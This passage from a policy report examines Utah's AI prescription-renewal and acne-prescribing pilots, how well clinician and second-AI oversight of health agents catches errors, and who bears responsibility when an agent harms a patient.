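About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. When doctors disagreed with the system, Doctronic rated the risk as minor-to-moderate at most. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. The lack of incidents is reassuring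 about the arrangement as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about the safety of the software alone, because a doctor had approved every renewal.

### Is a renewal routine?

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had heard of the agreement only after the service was live. It wrote that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", which it considered reserved for licensed practitioners. The patient may need a different dose, may have developed a side effect or started a drug that interacts with this one, or may no longer benefit from the treatment. Without reassessment, the board argued, patients can stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

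The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the division and the AI office replied that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They wrote that several medical professionals had vetted it before launch and that the system was required to ask about the things that worried the board. They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, complained that the letter had not come out of a public meeting, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. They also invited it to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group, but in July the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) still described doctors as wary of the programme.

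The state's main reply covers only phase 1, but the board's objection matters most in the later phases, when a patient may have taken the drug for days or weeks before a doctor sees the renewal, if one ever does. The two sides disagree less about the medicine itself than their letters suggest. Both accept that someone has to ask about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, but they disagree about whether software may ask these questions and act on the answers.

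The figures published in May support the board's view that renewals are not merely clerical. The system sent 28 per cent of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 69 per cent of those escalations appropriate, so about 19 per cent of all requests needed a doctor. A task that requires medical training in about a fifth of cases is hard to call administrative. But the figures also support the state's case, because the system itself identified the requests that needed a doctor. They don't show how many other cases it should have escalated. The 9 per cent in which doctors wanted more information gives some idea, although the second doctor usually thought the extra information unnecessary.

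### Renewing without the full record

Critics of the pilot also objected that Doctronic could renew a prescription without seeing the patient's medical record. The office discussed this objection in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed. An EHR may also show that the patient's kidneys are failing, her blood pressure is now too low, or she is pregnant. It may contain a letter in which a hospital told her to stop a drug that the pharmacy still has an active prescription for.

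The office believes ordinary practice is not much better informed. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they have never seen. A Utah pharmacist may supply an emergency refill without asking the prescriber, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The memorandum acknowledges that these comparisons have limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. The history in a record also matters most for long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic renews.

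The office considered three options. Option A would require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record or hold a free video appointment before any renewal. Option B would require it to recommend these steps and document the reason if the patient declined. Option C would leave the rules unchanged. The office recommended option B. It feared that option A would shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22 per cent of Utah adults by one estimate, and argued that the drug list already excluded the drugs for which a record matters most.

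That last argument is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes metformin and five statins. The office's own examples of useful laboratory results include kidney function for patients on metformin and liver enzymes for patients on statins. Option B also relies on patients to judge whether their record matters, and a patient who feels well has little reason to suspect that her kidney function has changed.

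For some drugs the office did propose stricter rules, after members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about them:

| Drug | Main danger | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide | Dangerous heart rhythms | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel (blood thinners) | Bleeding | Before each renewal, ask about signs of bleeding, including in the brain, about newly started aspirin or similar painkillers, and about recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" goes to a doctor. The first renewal lasts 30 days, and the patient sees a doctor at about day 90 and has a doctor's review twice a year after that, with current blood tests on file |
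| Prednisone, methylprednisolone and other steroids | High blood sugar, weakened bones, and adrenal glands that stop making enough hormone | No autonomous renewal of short, tapering courses. Patients on long-term prednisone see a doctor at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone (a diuretic for blood pressure) | Disturbed blood salts | A blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal, and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

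With these rules, the office conceded much of the board's case. It now wanted a doctor to reassess patients on the riskier drugs at fixed intervals, and it wrote in the same memorandum that Doctronic was "as a functional matter, exercising the clinical judgment" that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. The proposals still have a gap, because the safeguards for blood thinners do not mention ticagrelor, which is on the drug list and also causes bleeding. The contract changes listed in the office's FAQ include the removal of flecainide and of butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, but not the new rules for blood thinners, steroids and chlorthalidone.

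### What a clean record would establish

Suppose doctors review the first 250 renewals and find no serious error. If each renewal has the same chance *p* of a serious error, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent level. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, that rate is about 3/*n*, the rule of thumb used earlier for MIRA's prescriptions.

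After 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2 per cent. After 1,250 such cases, the total for the first two phases, it could still be as high as 0.24 per cent. A service that handled 10,000 renewals a month would make 120 serious errors a month at the first rate and 24 at the second. These figures are upper limits, not predictions, and the real rate may be far lower.

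The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only 80 per cent, the bound after 250 cases rises from 1.2 to 1.5 per cent. It further assumes that later patients and their drugs resemble the early ones. Counting each drug group separately matters because, if only 10 of the 250 renewals were for blood thinners, a clean record would be compatible with an error rate of about 26 per cent for those drugs.

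The doctors' checks are also a reliable guide to later performance only if the software stays the same, and it probably won't. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found many escalations overly cautious. The state, however, has called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Tuning the system to escalate less would make it somewhat different from the one the doctors checked. The agreement provides for regular updates but doesn't require the count of reviewed cases to restart after one.

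In phase 3, the difficulty is finding errors at all. Suppose the system makes 10 serious errors in a month and doctors check a random 5 per cent of renewals. Each error has a 95 per cent chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that the doctors see none of the 10 is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If they check 10 per cent, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The table shows two more variations.

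| Chance that reviewers find none of the errors | 5% sample | 10% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 errors in one month | 60% | 35% |
| The same, if reviewers recognise 80% of the errors they see | 66% | 43% |
| 10 errors a month for three months | 21% | 4% |

A 10 per cent sample would therefore probably expose a persistent fault within a few months. It would do much less for the patients affected in the meantime, because it catches on average only one error in ten. The other nine patients keep taking the drug unless the first error found prompts someone to search for similar cases. Pharmacists and patients can also complain, and Doctronic has a language model screen every conversation, though models used as judges have been weak at noticing what an answer leaves out. The state could also use the same number of doctors' hours better by having them check every blood thinner renewal and very few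 renewals of hay fever tablets.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

Seven months into the programme, Doctronic's pilot was still in phase 1. A doctor had approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, although some news stories describe the system as renewing prescriptions autonomously. The pilot had therefore not yet produced any evidence about the system acting alone. The original 12-month term, which ran until October 2026, does not renew automatically, so the office has to decide whether the pilot continues.

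Doctronic hopes to cover more drugs, including injectable diabetes drugs, once it has shown that the system is safe. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep." In a commentary that TechTarget quotes, she argues that once people have accepted an AI system, its maker may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the system first faced.

Utah has already widened its programme. Legion Health and August AI have joined Doctronic in renewing prescriptions, and in October 2026 the state let an AI system write first prescriptions for acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla Health to do this for 12 months, and only as its approved proposal describes. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and use their phones to scan their faces from five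 angles. The system grades the acne, draws up a treatment plan and, if appropriate, prescribes a cream or gel such as tretinoin, clindamycin or azelaic acid. It may not prescribe oral drugs, and it must block or escalate severe cases and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

Under the state's terms, as the office sets them out, doctors are involved in all three stages of the pilot. In stage 1, two independent Utah-licensed doctors must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. In stage 2, doctors review the prescriptions each week after the system has issued them. In stage 3, they check a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent, plus any case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement. News reports differ on whether a doctor is involved. The headline of Sunil (2026), *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, suggests that none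 is. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* mentions only the absence of an in-person visit, while ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports the company's statement that two doctors approve each early prescription.

The headline is therefore wrong about the pilot's first patients but would be right about most patients in stage 3. The company says stage 1 covers 100 patients and lasts at least four weeks, and stage 2 covers up to 500 and lasts at least eight. On that schedule, doctors should see every case until late December at the earliest. To advance, the system needs 95 per cent agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

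Nolla's acne system diagnoses the condition and chooses the treatment itself. When Doctronic renews a drug, a clinician has already done both, and the patient has usually taken the drug for months without serious trouble. But a wrong acne cream usually means irritated skin or a few wasted weeks, whereas a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. After 100 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 per cent. That may be tolerable for an acne cream, since doctors will still check every case in stage 2, but it would be far too high for a blood thinner such as apixaban.

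## What clinician oversight can and cannot do

Doctors approve every prescription at the start of Utah's Doctronic and Nolla pilots, and most developers of health agents say a clinician will oversee their product too. How much this protects patients depends on whether the clinician can notice a mistake and stop it.

### When a reviewer can stop an error

A clinician who oversees an agent needs the skill to recognise an error, enough time and authority to reject the agent's output, and the relevant facts, including any that the agent did not collect. For the oversight to be real, she must also be able to reject the output without losing pay, missing targets or getting into trouble with her employer.

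If the agent writes "no side effects" in its summary of the 72-year-old woman's renewal request, an expert doctor with an hour to spare will probably still approve it, because nothing on the screen shows that the patient is dizzy. A doctor with the full record may miss the dizziness if 80 other renewals are waiting. A third doctor may notice it and approve the renewal anyway, because her clinic treats refusals as a sign of slow work.

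Supervising an agent also takes skills that medical training does not cover. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agents to Governance*, propose that every clinician who works with agents should be able to block an inappropriate request, such as an agent asking for a patient's social history in order to renew a drug. They want hospitals to give staff protected time for more advanced training.

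The people Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed in late 2025 mostly treated oversight as a fixed feature of medicine. One researcher called current systems "0% autonomous". A professor described an assistant that helps program brain stimulators and cuts the clinician's work from fifteen minutes per patient to five, though the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. Another interviewee thought that "verification is probably a bigger bottleneck than generation". If she is right, better agents will not save much clinical time until clinicians can check their work faster.

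### Four ways to arrange the review

Hospitals can combine the following arrangements, and Utah's pilots do.

| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review of every decision | Errors visible in the material on the reviewer's screen, before they reach the patient | Errors that depend on a fact nobody collected, or that take longer to find than the reviewer has |
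| Retrospective review of every decision | The same errors, plus some that become visible only when the patient returns or a test result arrives | Harm that happens before the review, such as a bleed in the first few days |
| Review of a random sample | Faults that recur in many patients | Most individual errors, and most rare ones |
| Escalation chosen by the agent | Errors in cases that the agent flags as doubtful | Errors in cases that the agent treats as routine |

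Some services fall between these types. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan. A general practitioner has to rate each reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. By then the patient may have read a bad reply, but has had little time to act on it.

Clinicians who check cases one at a time can miss a fault that would be obvious across a thousand cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used the program before anyone independent tested it. When researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts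 were false. The doctors using it saw one alert at a time and could not have calculated either figure. A hospital therefore needs someone who tracks the agent's results across all patients and can switch it off or go back to an earlier version.

### Errors that the agent does not flag

Escalation reserves doctors' time for difficult cases, but an agent usually decides whether to escalate using the same model and the same facts that produced its answer. If the patient never mentioned black stools, nothing in the conversation signals a problem. If the model has learned a false association between a symptom and a harmless cause, it may give the wrong answer with high confidence. The chatbots in the psychiatric triage study were highly confident in every emergency that they underrated.

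Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases and makes 50 serious errors. It escalates 100 cases to doctors, including 30 of the errors. The doctors find an error in 30% of the cases they review, and may well conclude that the agent is good at recognising its limits. The other 20 errors are among the 900 cases that no doctor sees, so counting how many escalations were justified, as Utah did, cannot reveal them.

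Some safeguards do not depend on the agent's assessment. A clinic can require a doctor's involvement when a case includes certain drugs or patient answers, as Utah's AI office proposed for patients on blood thinners who report any sign of bleeding. It can also send doctors a random sample of the cases the agent did not escalate.

An agent that fails to flag a problem can also mislead a clinician looking at the same case. In a small British study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary screening.

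### Supervised AMIE

Vedadi and colleagues tested prior review with a version of Google's AMIE that takes a patient's history but leaves every individual diagnosis and recommendation to a doctor. One agent asks questions until it can propose some likely diagnoses, asks more to distinguish between them, and then gives the patient a summary to correct. A separate guardrail agent checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE acknowledged the worry and said that it could not discuss specific possibilities.

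AMIE then writes a note with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The reviewing doctor sees the full conversation, the note and the message side by side. She can edit the note and the message, and must either send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor repeated the same scenario with AMIE, with one of 20 early-career primary care doctors, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who in the United States often work under a doctor's supervision. Like AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold individual advice. Experienced doctors then reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them, and a separate panel of doctors graded the results.

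| Result | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as graded by software | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Panel rated overall quality after review as good | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The comparison favours AMIE because doctors learn to test diagnoses aloud as they take a history, and those in the study had no training to stop doing so. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

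The reviewers' edits made AMIE's diagnoses worse in 22 per cent of scenarios and better in at most 7 per cent. The panel thought the reviewer had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43 per cent. However, the reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented, and they often added advice to seek more urgent care. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that some edits served purposes the panel was not grading, such as billing, and point out that the best notes had the most room to get worse.

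Reviewing a case took about 40 per cent less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text. The consultations came from an earlier study, so differences between the doctors or cases may account for part of the gap. Reviewers found the work demanding, and they took slightly longer to review AMIE's notes than the clinicians' notes, probably because AMIE wrote more.

The reviewers also lacked some of the information they needed. AMIE asked about 64 per cent of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed, more than either group of clinicians did. A good doctor would not ask about every one, but when AMIE had not asked about a sign, the reviewer could find out only by requesting another consultation. In interviews afterwards, reviewers said they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly.

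### What doctors do with faulty advice

In the AMIE study, nobody planted errors to see whether the reviewers would catch them. Other researchers have done so to measure automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and question language models, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult advice from GPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85 per cent. Both scores cover all six cases, so the gap on the three cases with faulty advice was probably about twice as large. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot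 show whether the training helped.

Showing sources does not always stop doctors from accepting a model's wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. The model's answers led them to correct 110 mistakes and to abandon 23 correct answers. When the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, doctors who thought that no citation supported the model's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought that at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

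These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing citations may simply have been harder. Still, the result raises a concern about the FDA's guidance on decision support, which relies on a professional being able to review the basis of a recommendation. A doctor may do so, find the basis persuasive and accept a wrong answer.

Experience reduces clinicians' tendency to follow wrong advice but does not remove it. Sánchez's review describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent and that of very experienced readers from 82 to 46 per cent. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the experiment shows that the bias exists but not how often it causes harm. In another study in the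 review, doctors did about as badly when they thought the wrong advice came from a human expert.

Clinicians accepted computer errors before language models existed, and this affected real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the misreading in a quarter of cases, and it led to unnecessary drugs in a tenth of cases.

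Tao and colleagues reported a more reassuring result with a chatbot that interviewed real patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's report from those of doctors who had not, so the doctors were apparently not copying it. They might still have missed a serious error in the report. In the Nairobi trial, clinical officers made the opposite mistake and often disregarded sound advice. Clinicians therefore need to become better at telling good advice from bad, because simply urging them to be more sceptical would lead them to reject more good advice as well.

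### Whether reviewers keep their skills

A reviewer who rarely makes decisions herself might gradually lose the ability to recognise a bad one. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths and used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. In the three months before its introduction, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the examinations they did without the software.

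Other changes may explain part of the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme at the same time, and the centres nearly doubled their number of examinations by taking more patients from the waiting list. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), an outside expert also warned against blaming AI alone. But even with the software on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, lower than before the centres had it.

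Later work has not found a lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The share of less experienced doctors' examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software and was 36.3 per cent after its removal. Experienced doctors' rate stayed between 27 and 28 per cent throughout. The paper also cites a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline.

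The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using the software, but that would not help a hospital that never intends to remove its agent. The Norwegian study was also too small to rule out a loss. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a drop of about five percentage points, almost as large as the Polish one.

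Finding polyps is a visual skill, and nobody has shown that reviewing an agent's prescriptions or diagnoses erodes clinicians' skills in the same way. A hospital could reduce the risk cheaply by having its reviewers handle some cases from the start without the agent and comparing their decisions over time.

### How volume weakens a check

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of GPT-4 in which doctors spent about nine minutes on each written case, with or without the model. At that speed, a doctor gets through six or seven cases an hour. An agent can produce hundreds, so hospitals will want reviewers to go faster. We lack direct measurements of how many errors reviewers miss as the volume grows, so the figures below are invented to show how they could come to miss more.

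Suppose a full review takes six minutes. The doctor spends one minute on the agent's summary, two comparing it with the patient's record and three reading the conversation. A doctor with less time stops after the first or second step. The agent makes a serious error in 2.5 per cent of cases. Of every ten errors, two are visible in the summary, three only in the record and three only in the conversation. The other two can be found only by contacting or examining the patient.

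| Cases per hour | Minutes per case | Cases in a 40-hour week | Serious errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 400 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 | 3 | 800 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 1 | 2,400 | 60 | 12 | 48 |

With six times as many cases, reviewers miss 24 times as many errors. They also catch more errors each week, 12 instead of 8, so a manager who looked only at errors caught would think the review was improving.

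The example assumes that the doctor works equally well all week, but real reviewers get tired, which would make the results worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, wrong AI advice led a pathologist to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seems to have made the resulting errors larger.

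Human checking can sometimes be reduced without worsening care. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with over 100,000 women, in which AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent compared with the usual two-radiologist reading. Cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. Sánchez suggests, as an untested explanation, that a radiologist can check a marked spot on an image quickly, while checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one.

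At six minutes each, reviewing 10,000 renewals a month would take 1,000 hours, the work of more than six full-time doctors. To find out how fast its reviewers can safely work, a hospital could add some deliberately faulty drafts to the queue, as the experiments did, and block them from taking effect. The share of these drafts that reviewers catch at each speed would be far more informative than their approval rate.

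### "A clinician in the loop makes it safe"

Many companies and officials rely on an argument like this one:

1. An agent sometimes makes decisions that would harm a patient.
2. A clinician reviews each decision before it takes effect.
3. A clinician who reviews a harmful decision will usually recognise it and stop it.
4. Few harmful decisions therefore reach patients.

Evidence supports clinician oversight. The dermatology doctors were more accurate with the model than alone, and they kept their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time when the model was wrong. AMIE's reviewers removed invented details. Doctors approved every renewal in the first months of Utah's pilot, and nobody reported a serious safety incident.

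The third premise is the weak one because it assumes that all five conditions of oversight are met. Doctors in the experiments had minutes per case and no other work, yet they still accepted many errors. In a clinic, the reviewer may have only seconds and see only the agent's account of the patient. Missing a third of harmful decisions might be acceptable if the agent rarely makes any, but then most of the safety comes from the agent. The argument works for a hospital that has measured how many errors its own reviewers catch. Other hospitals can infer from a clinician's signature only that someone had the opportunity to object.

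### "The clinician makes a better agent worse"

Others draw the opposite conclusion from much of the same research:

1. On some tasks, an agent working alone is more accurate than clinicians.
2. When clinicians can change the agent's output, the result is no better than the agent's own, and sometimes worse.
3. A step that costs time and does not improve care should go.
4. On those tasks, the clinician should therefore be removed.

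In the 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later randomised trials, one on managing patients and one on diagnosis. In both, AI improved the doctors' performance, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The edits to AMIE's diagnoses are consistent with these results. One precedent for removing the clinician is the system that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, which detected 87 per cent of cases in a trial of 900 people, without a specialist rereading the images.

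The second premise is less secure than these results suggest. The doctors in the GPT-4 trial could question a chatbot, and many may have done so poorly. They were not reviewing a finished answer, so the trial provides little evidence about oversight. All these language model studies also used written cases or actors, with the relevant facts available to anyone who asked. In practice, a reviewer may know something the agent does not, such as how ill the patient looked last week.

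Average scores can also hide the main benefit of a reviewer. Suppose a doctor's edits make 20 notes in 1,000 slightly worse and stop one fatal dose. A panel that grades the quality of notes would give the edited notes a lower average score, although most patients would want the doctor to keep reviewing. None of these studies was large enough to measure how often a reviewer prevents a rare disaster.

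The argument does work against reviewing everything in the same way. If doctors' changes to an agent's hay fever renewals don't help patients, the doctors should spend that time on blood thinner renewals or on phoning patients instead. The retinal system is a sensible model for reducing review further, because its makers tested it on one narrow task without a specialist before anyone used it that way. There is no comparable evidence for an agent that treats patients with several diseases.

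### Supervision by a second AI

A second AI can read every conversation in full, which no hospital could pay doctors to do. AMIE's guardrail agent is a simple example that enforces only one rule, against giving individual advice. The panel found no case in which AMIE had definitely given such advice, but only one evaluator rated each conversation, and doctors often disagree about what counts as advice.

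A second AI can also direct a doctor's attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of the advice in each case, produced by three models from other companies or model families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the two cues together, so either may have produced most of the gain.

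The US government is funding a more ambitious project, ADVOCATE, to develop an agent that treats heart patients and a "supervisory agent" as well. The patient-facing agent is meant to write and change prescriptions, among other tasks, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). ARPA-H, the agency in charge, wants the supervisor to check that clinical agents remain safe and effective after hospitals begin using them. A consultancy's summary, EverGlade's *ARPA-H Launches ADVOCATE to Transform Cardiovascular Care with Agentic AI*, adds that the supervisor should work in real time, for any disease, and without overburdening clinicians. The programme lasts 39 months, so evidence on whether the supervisor works is probably years away.

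A second AI is more useful as a supervisor if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an agent makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 cases. A supervisor that catches 90 per cent of them leaves two. But if half of the errors come from a weakness that both systems share, the supervisor misses all ten of those and one of the other ten, leaving 11. Shared weaknesses are likely when both models were trained on similar texts, and using a supervisor from another company reduces this risk but does not remove it. Adding agents can also create errors. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research in which agents that rarely invented facts on their own did so at rates approaching 14 per cent when linked in a chain, because later agents built on earlier mistakes.

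The supervisor also needs the power to block an order, and its operators have to resist adjusting it to raise fewer alarms whenever it slows the clinic down. Most importantly, it needs information that the first agent did not have. If the woman never mentioned her dizziness, the supervisor will not detect the problem from the conversation alone, but it might if it can see her last blood pressure readings or arrange for a nurse to call her a week later.

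## Responsibility when an agent causes harm

Even with careful oversight, some of an agent's mistakes will reach patients. When one injures a patient, the patient or the family will want to know who is responsible. That question can mean four different things, and answering it in one sense may not answer it in the others.

### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose again that a doctor renews the dizzy woman's tablets without asking how she is, and the woman falls and breaks her hip. The renewal helped to cause the fall. The doctor deserves blame, because she could easily have asked. She or her insurer owes the woman compensation for the operation and the months of lost mobility. The doctor also has to answer to the state medical board.

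Here one person is responsible in all four senses, but people are often responsible in some senses and not others. A surgeon who gives an antibiotic may cause a fatal allergic reaction that nobody could have predicted, and she deserves no blame for it. A hospital usually has to pay for a nurse's careless mistake even if its managers did everything right. A doctor who sees patients while drunk can lose his licence even if he hasn't hurt anyone.

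A health agent can be responsible only in the causal sense. It has no money or licence to lose, and few people think today's software can deserve blame. Any blame, compensation or professional discipline must therefore fall on people and organisations. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that accountability and liability were among the leading concerns in 58 sources. Only 12 of those sources dealt with agents in a strict sense, so much of the debate still rests on experience with simpler software.

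### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody may deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias made this argument about learning machines in 2004, in a paper called *The responsibility gap*, and Robert Sparrow made a related one about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Applied to a health agent, their combined argument is:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
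2. An agent's behaviour comes from its training, and nobody wrote the rule behind a particular decision.
3. The developers therefore could not foresee that decision, and they do not control the agent while it is in use.
4. The doctor or hospital using the agent could not foresee or control the decision either, because an autonomous agent decides without them.
5. The agent itself cannot deserve blame, since nothing anyone does to it would count as punishment.
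6. When an agent harms a patient, there may therefore be nobody who deserves blame.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the responsibility gap. Sparrow went further, arguing that someone must be answerable for deaths in war, so armies should not use weapons when nobody can be held responsible for the deaths they cause. Applied to medicine, his argument would rule out letting agents make life-and-death decisions.

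The argument requires too much foresight. A company that sells a blood thinner cannot predict which patients will bleed, but it knows that some will, and we blame it if it fails to warn them. The developers of an agent are in a similar position. Matthias had in mind machines that keep learning during use, whereas a health agent usually runs on the same model until its next update. Its developers can test that model and estimate how often and in what kinds of cases it fails. If they knew that it handled kidney disease badly and released it anyway, they could have foreseen that it would harm some patients with the disease, even if they could not have predicted which ones.

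The decision to deploy the agent also matters. A company decides which drugs its agent may renew, and a hospital decides how many orders one doctor has to check. We can blame people for these decisions even if they didn't foresee a particular patient's injury. A defender of the responsibility gap can answer that some of these decisions will have been reasonable. An agent might be safer than the clinic it replaced and still make a kind of error that no test had revealed, and blaming its makers for that would be unfair. But medicine already has blameless harms, such as a first allergic reaction, and we don't conclude from them that doctors should stop prescribing.

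People can also accept responsibility in advance. A ship's captain answers for what the crew does while she is asleep, because she took the post on those terms. Sparrow thought it unfair to hold a commanding officer responsible for an autonomous weapon, because the officer does not choose its targets. His objection is much weaker if the person freely agrees to be responsible, knows how often the system fails, and can switch it off. It still applies to a junior doctor whose employer puts her name on an agent's prescriptions as a condition of the job.

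Since 1988 the United States has compensated people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. The money comes from a tax on each dose. A similar charge on each of an agent's decisions could pay for the injuries it causes. If an agent seriously injured one patient in 10,000 renewals and the average injury cost $200,000, the charge would have to be $20 per renewal, five times the $4 that Doctronic's patients pay. At one injury in 100,000 it would be $2. A fund like this would pay patients quickly, but families would not learn from it what went wrong, and a company with cheap cover might have little reason to improve its product.

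The remaining responsibility gap is fairly small and consists of harms that nobody had reason to expect from an agent that people had good reason to use. A more common problem will be finding out who was at fault. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* that when several agents work together, one agent's error can pass through the others until nobody can trace it to a single component. Somebody may well deserve blame then, but the patient will struggle to prove it without good records.

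### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who does not deserve it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots misread the situation. Much of the blame went to the pilots, although years of automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

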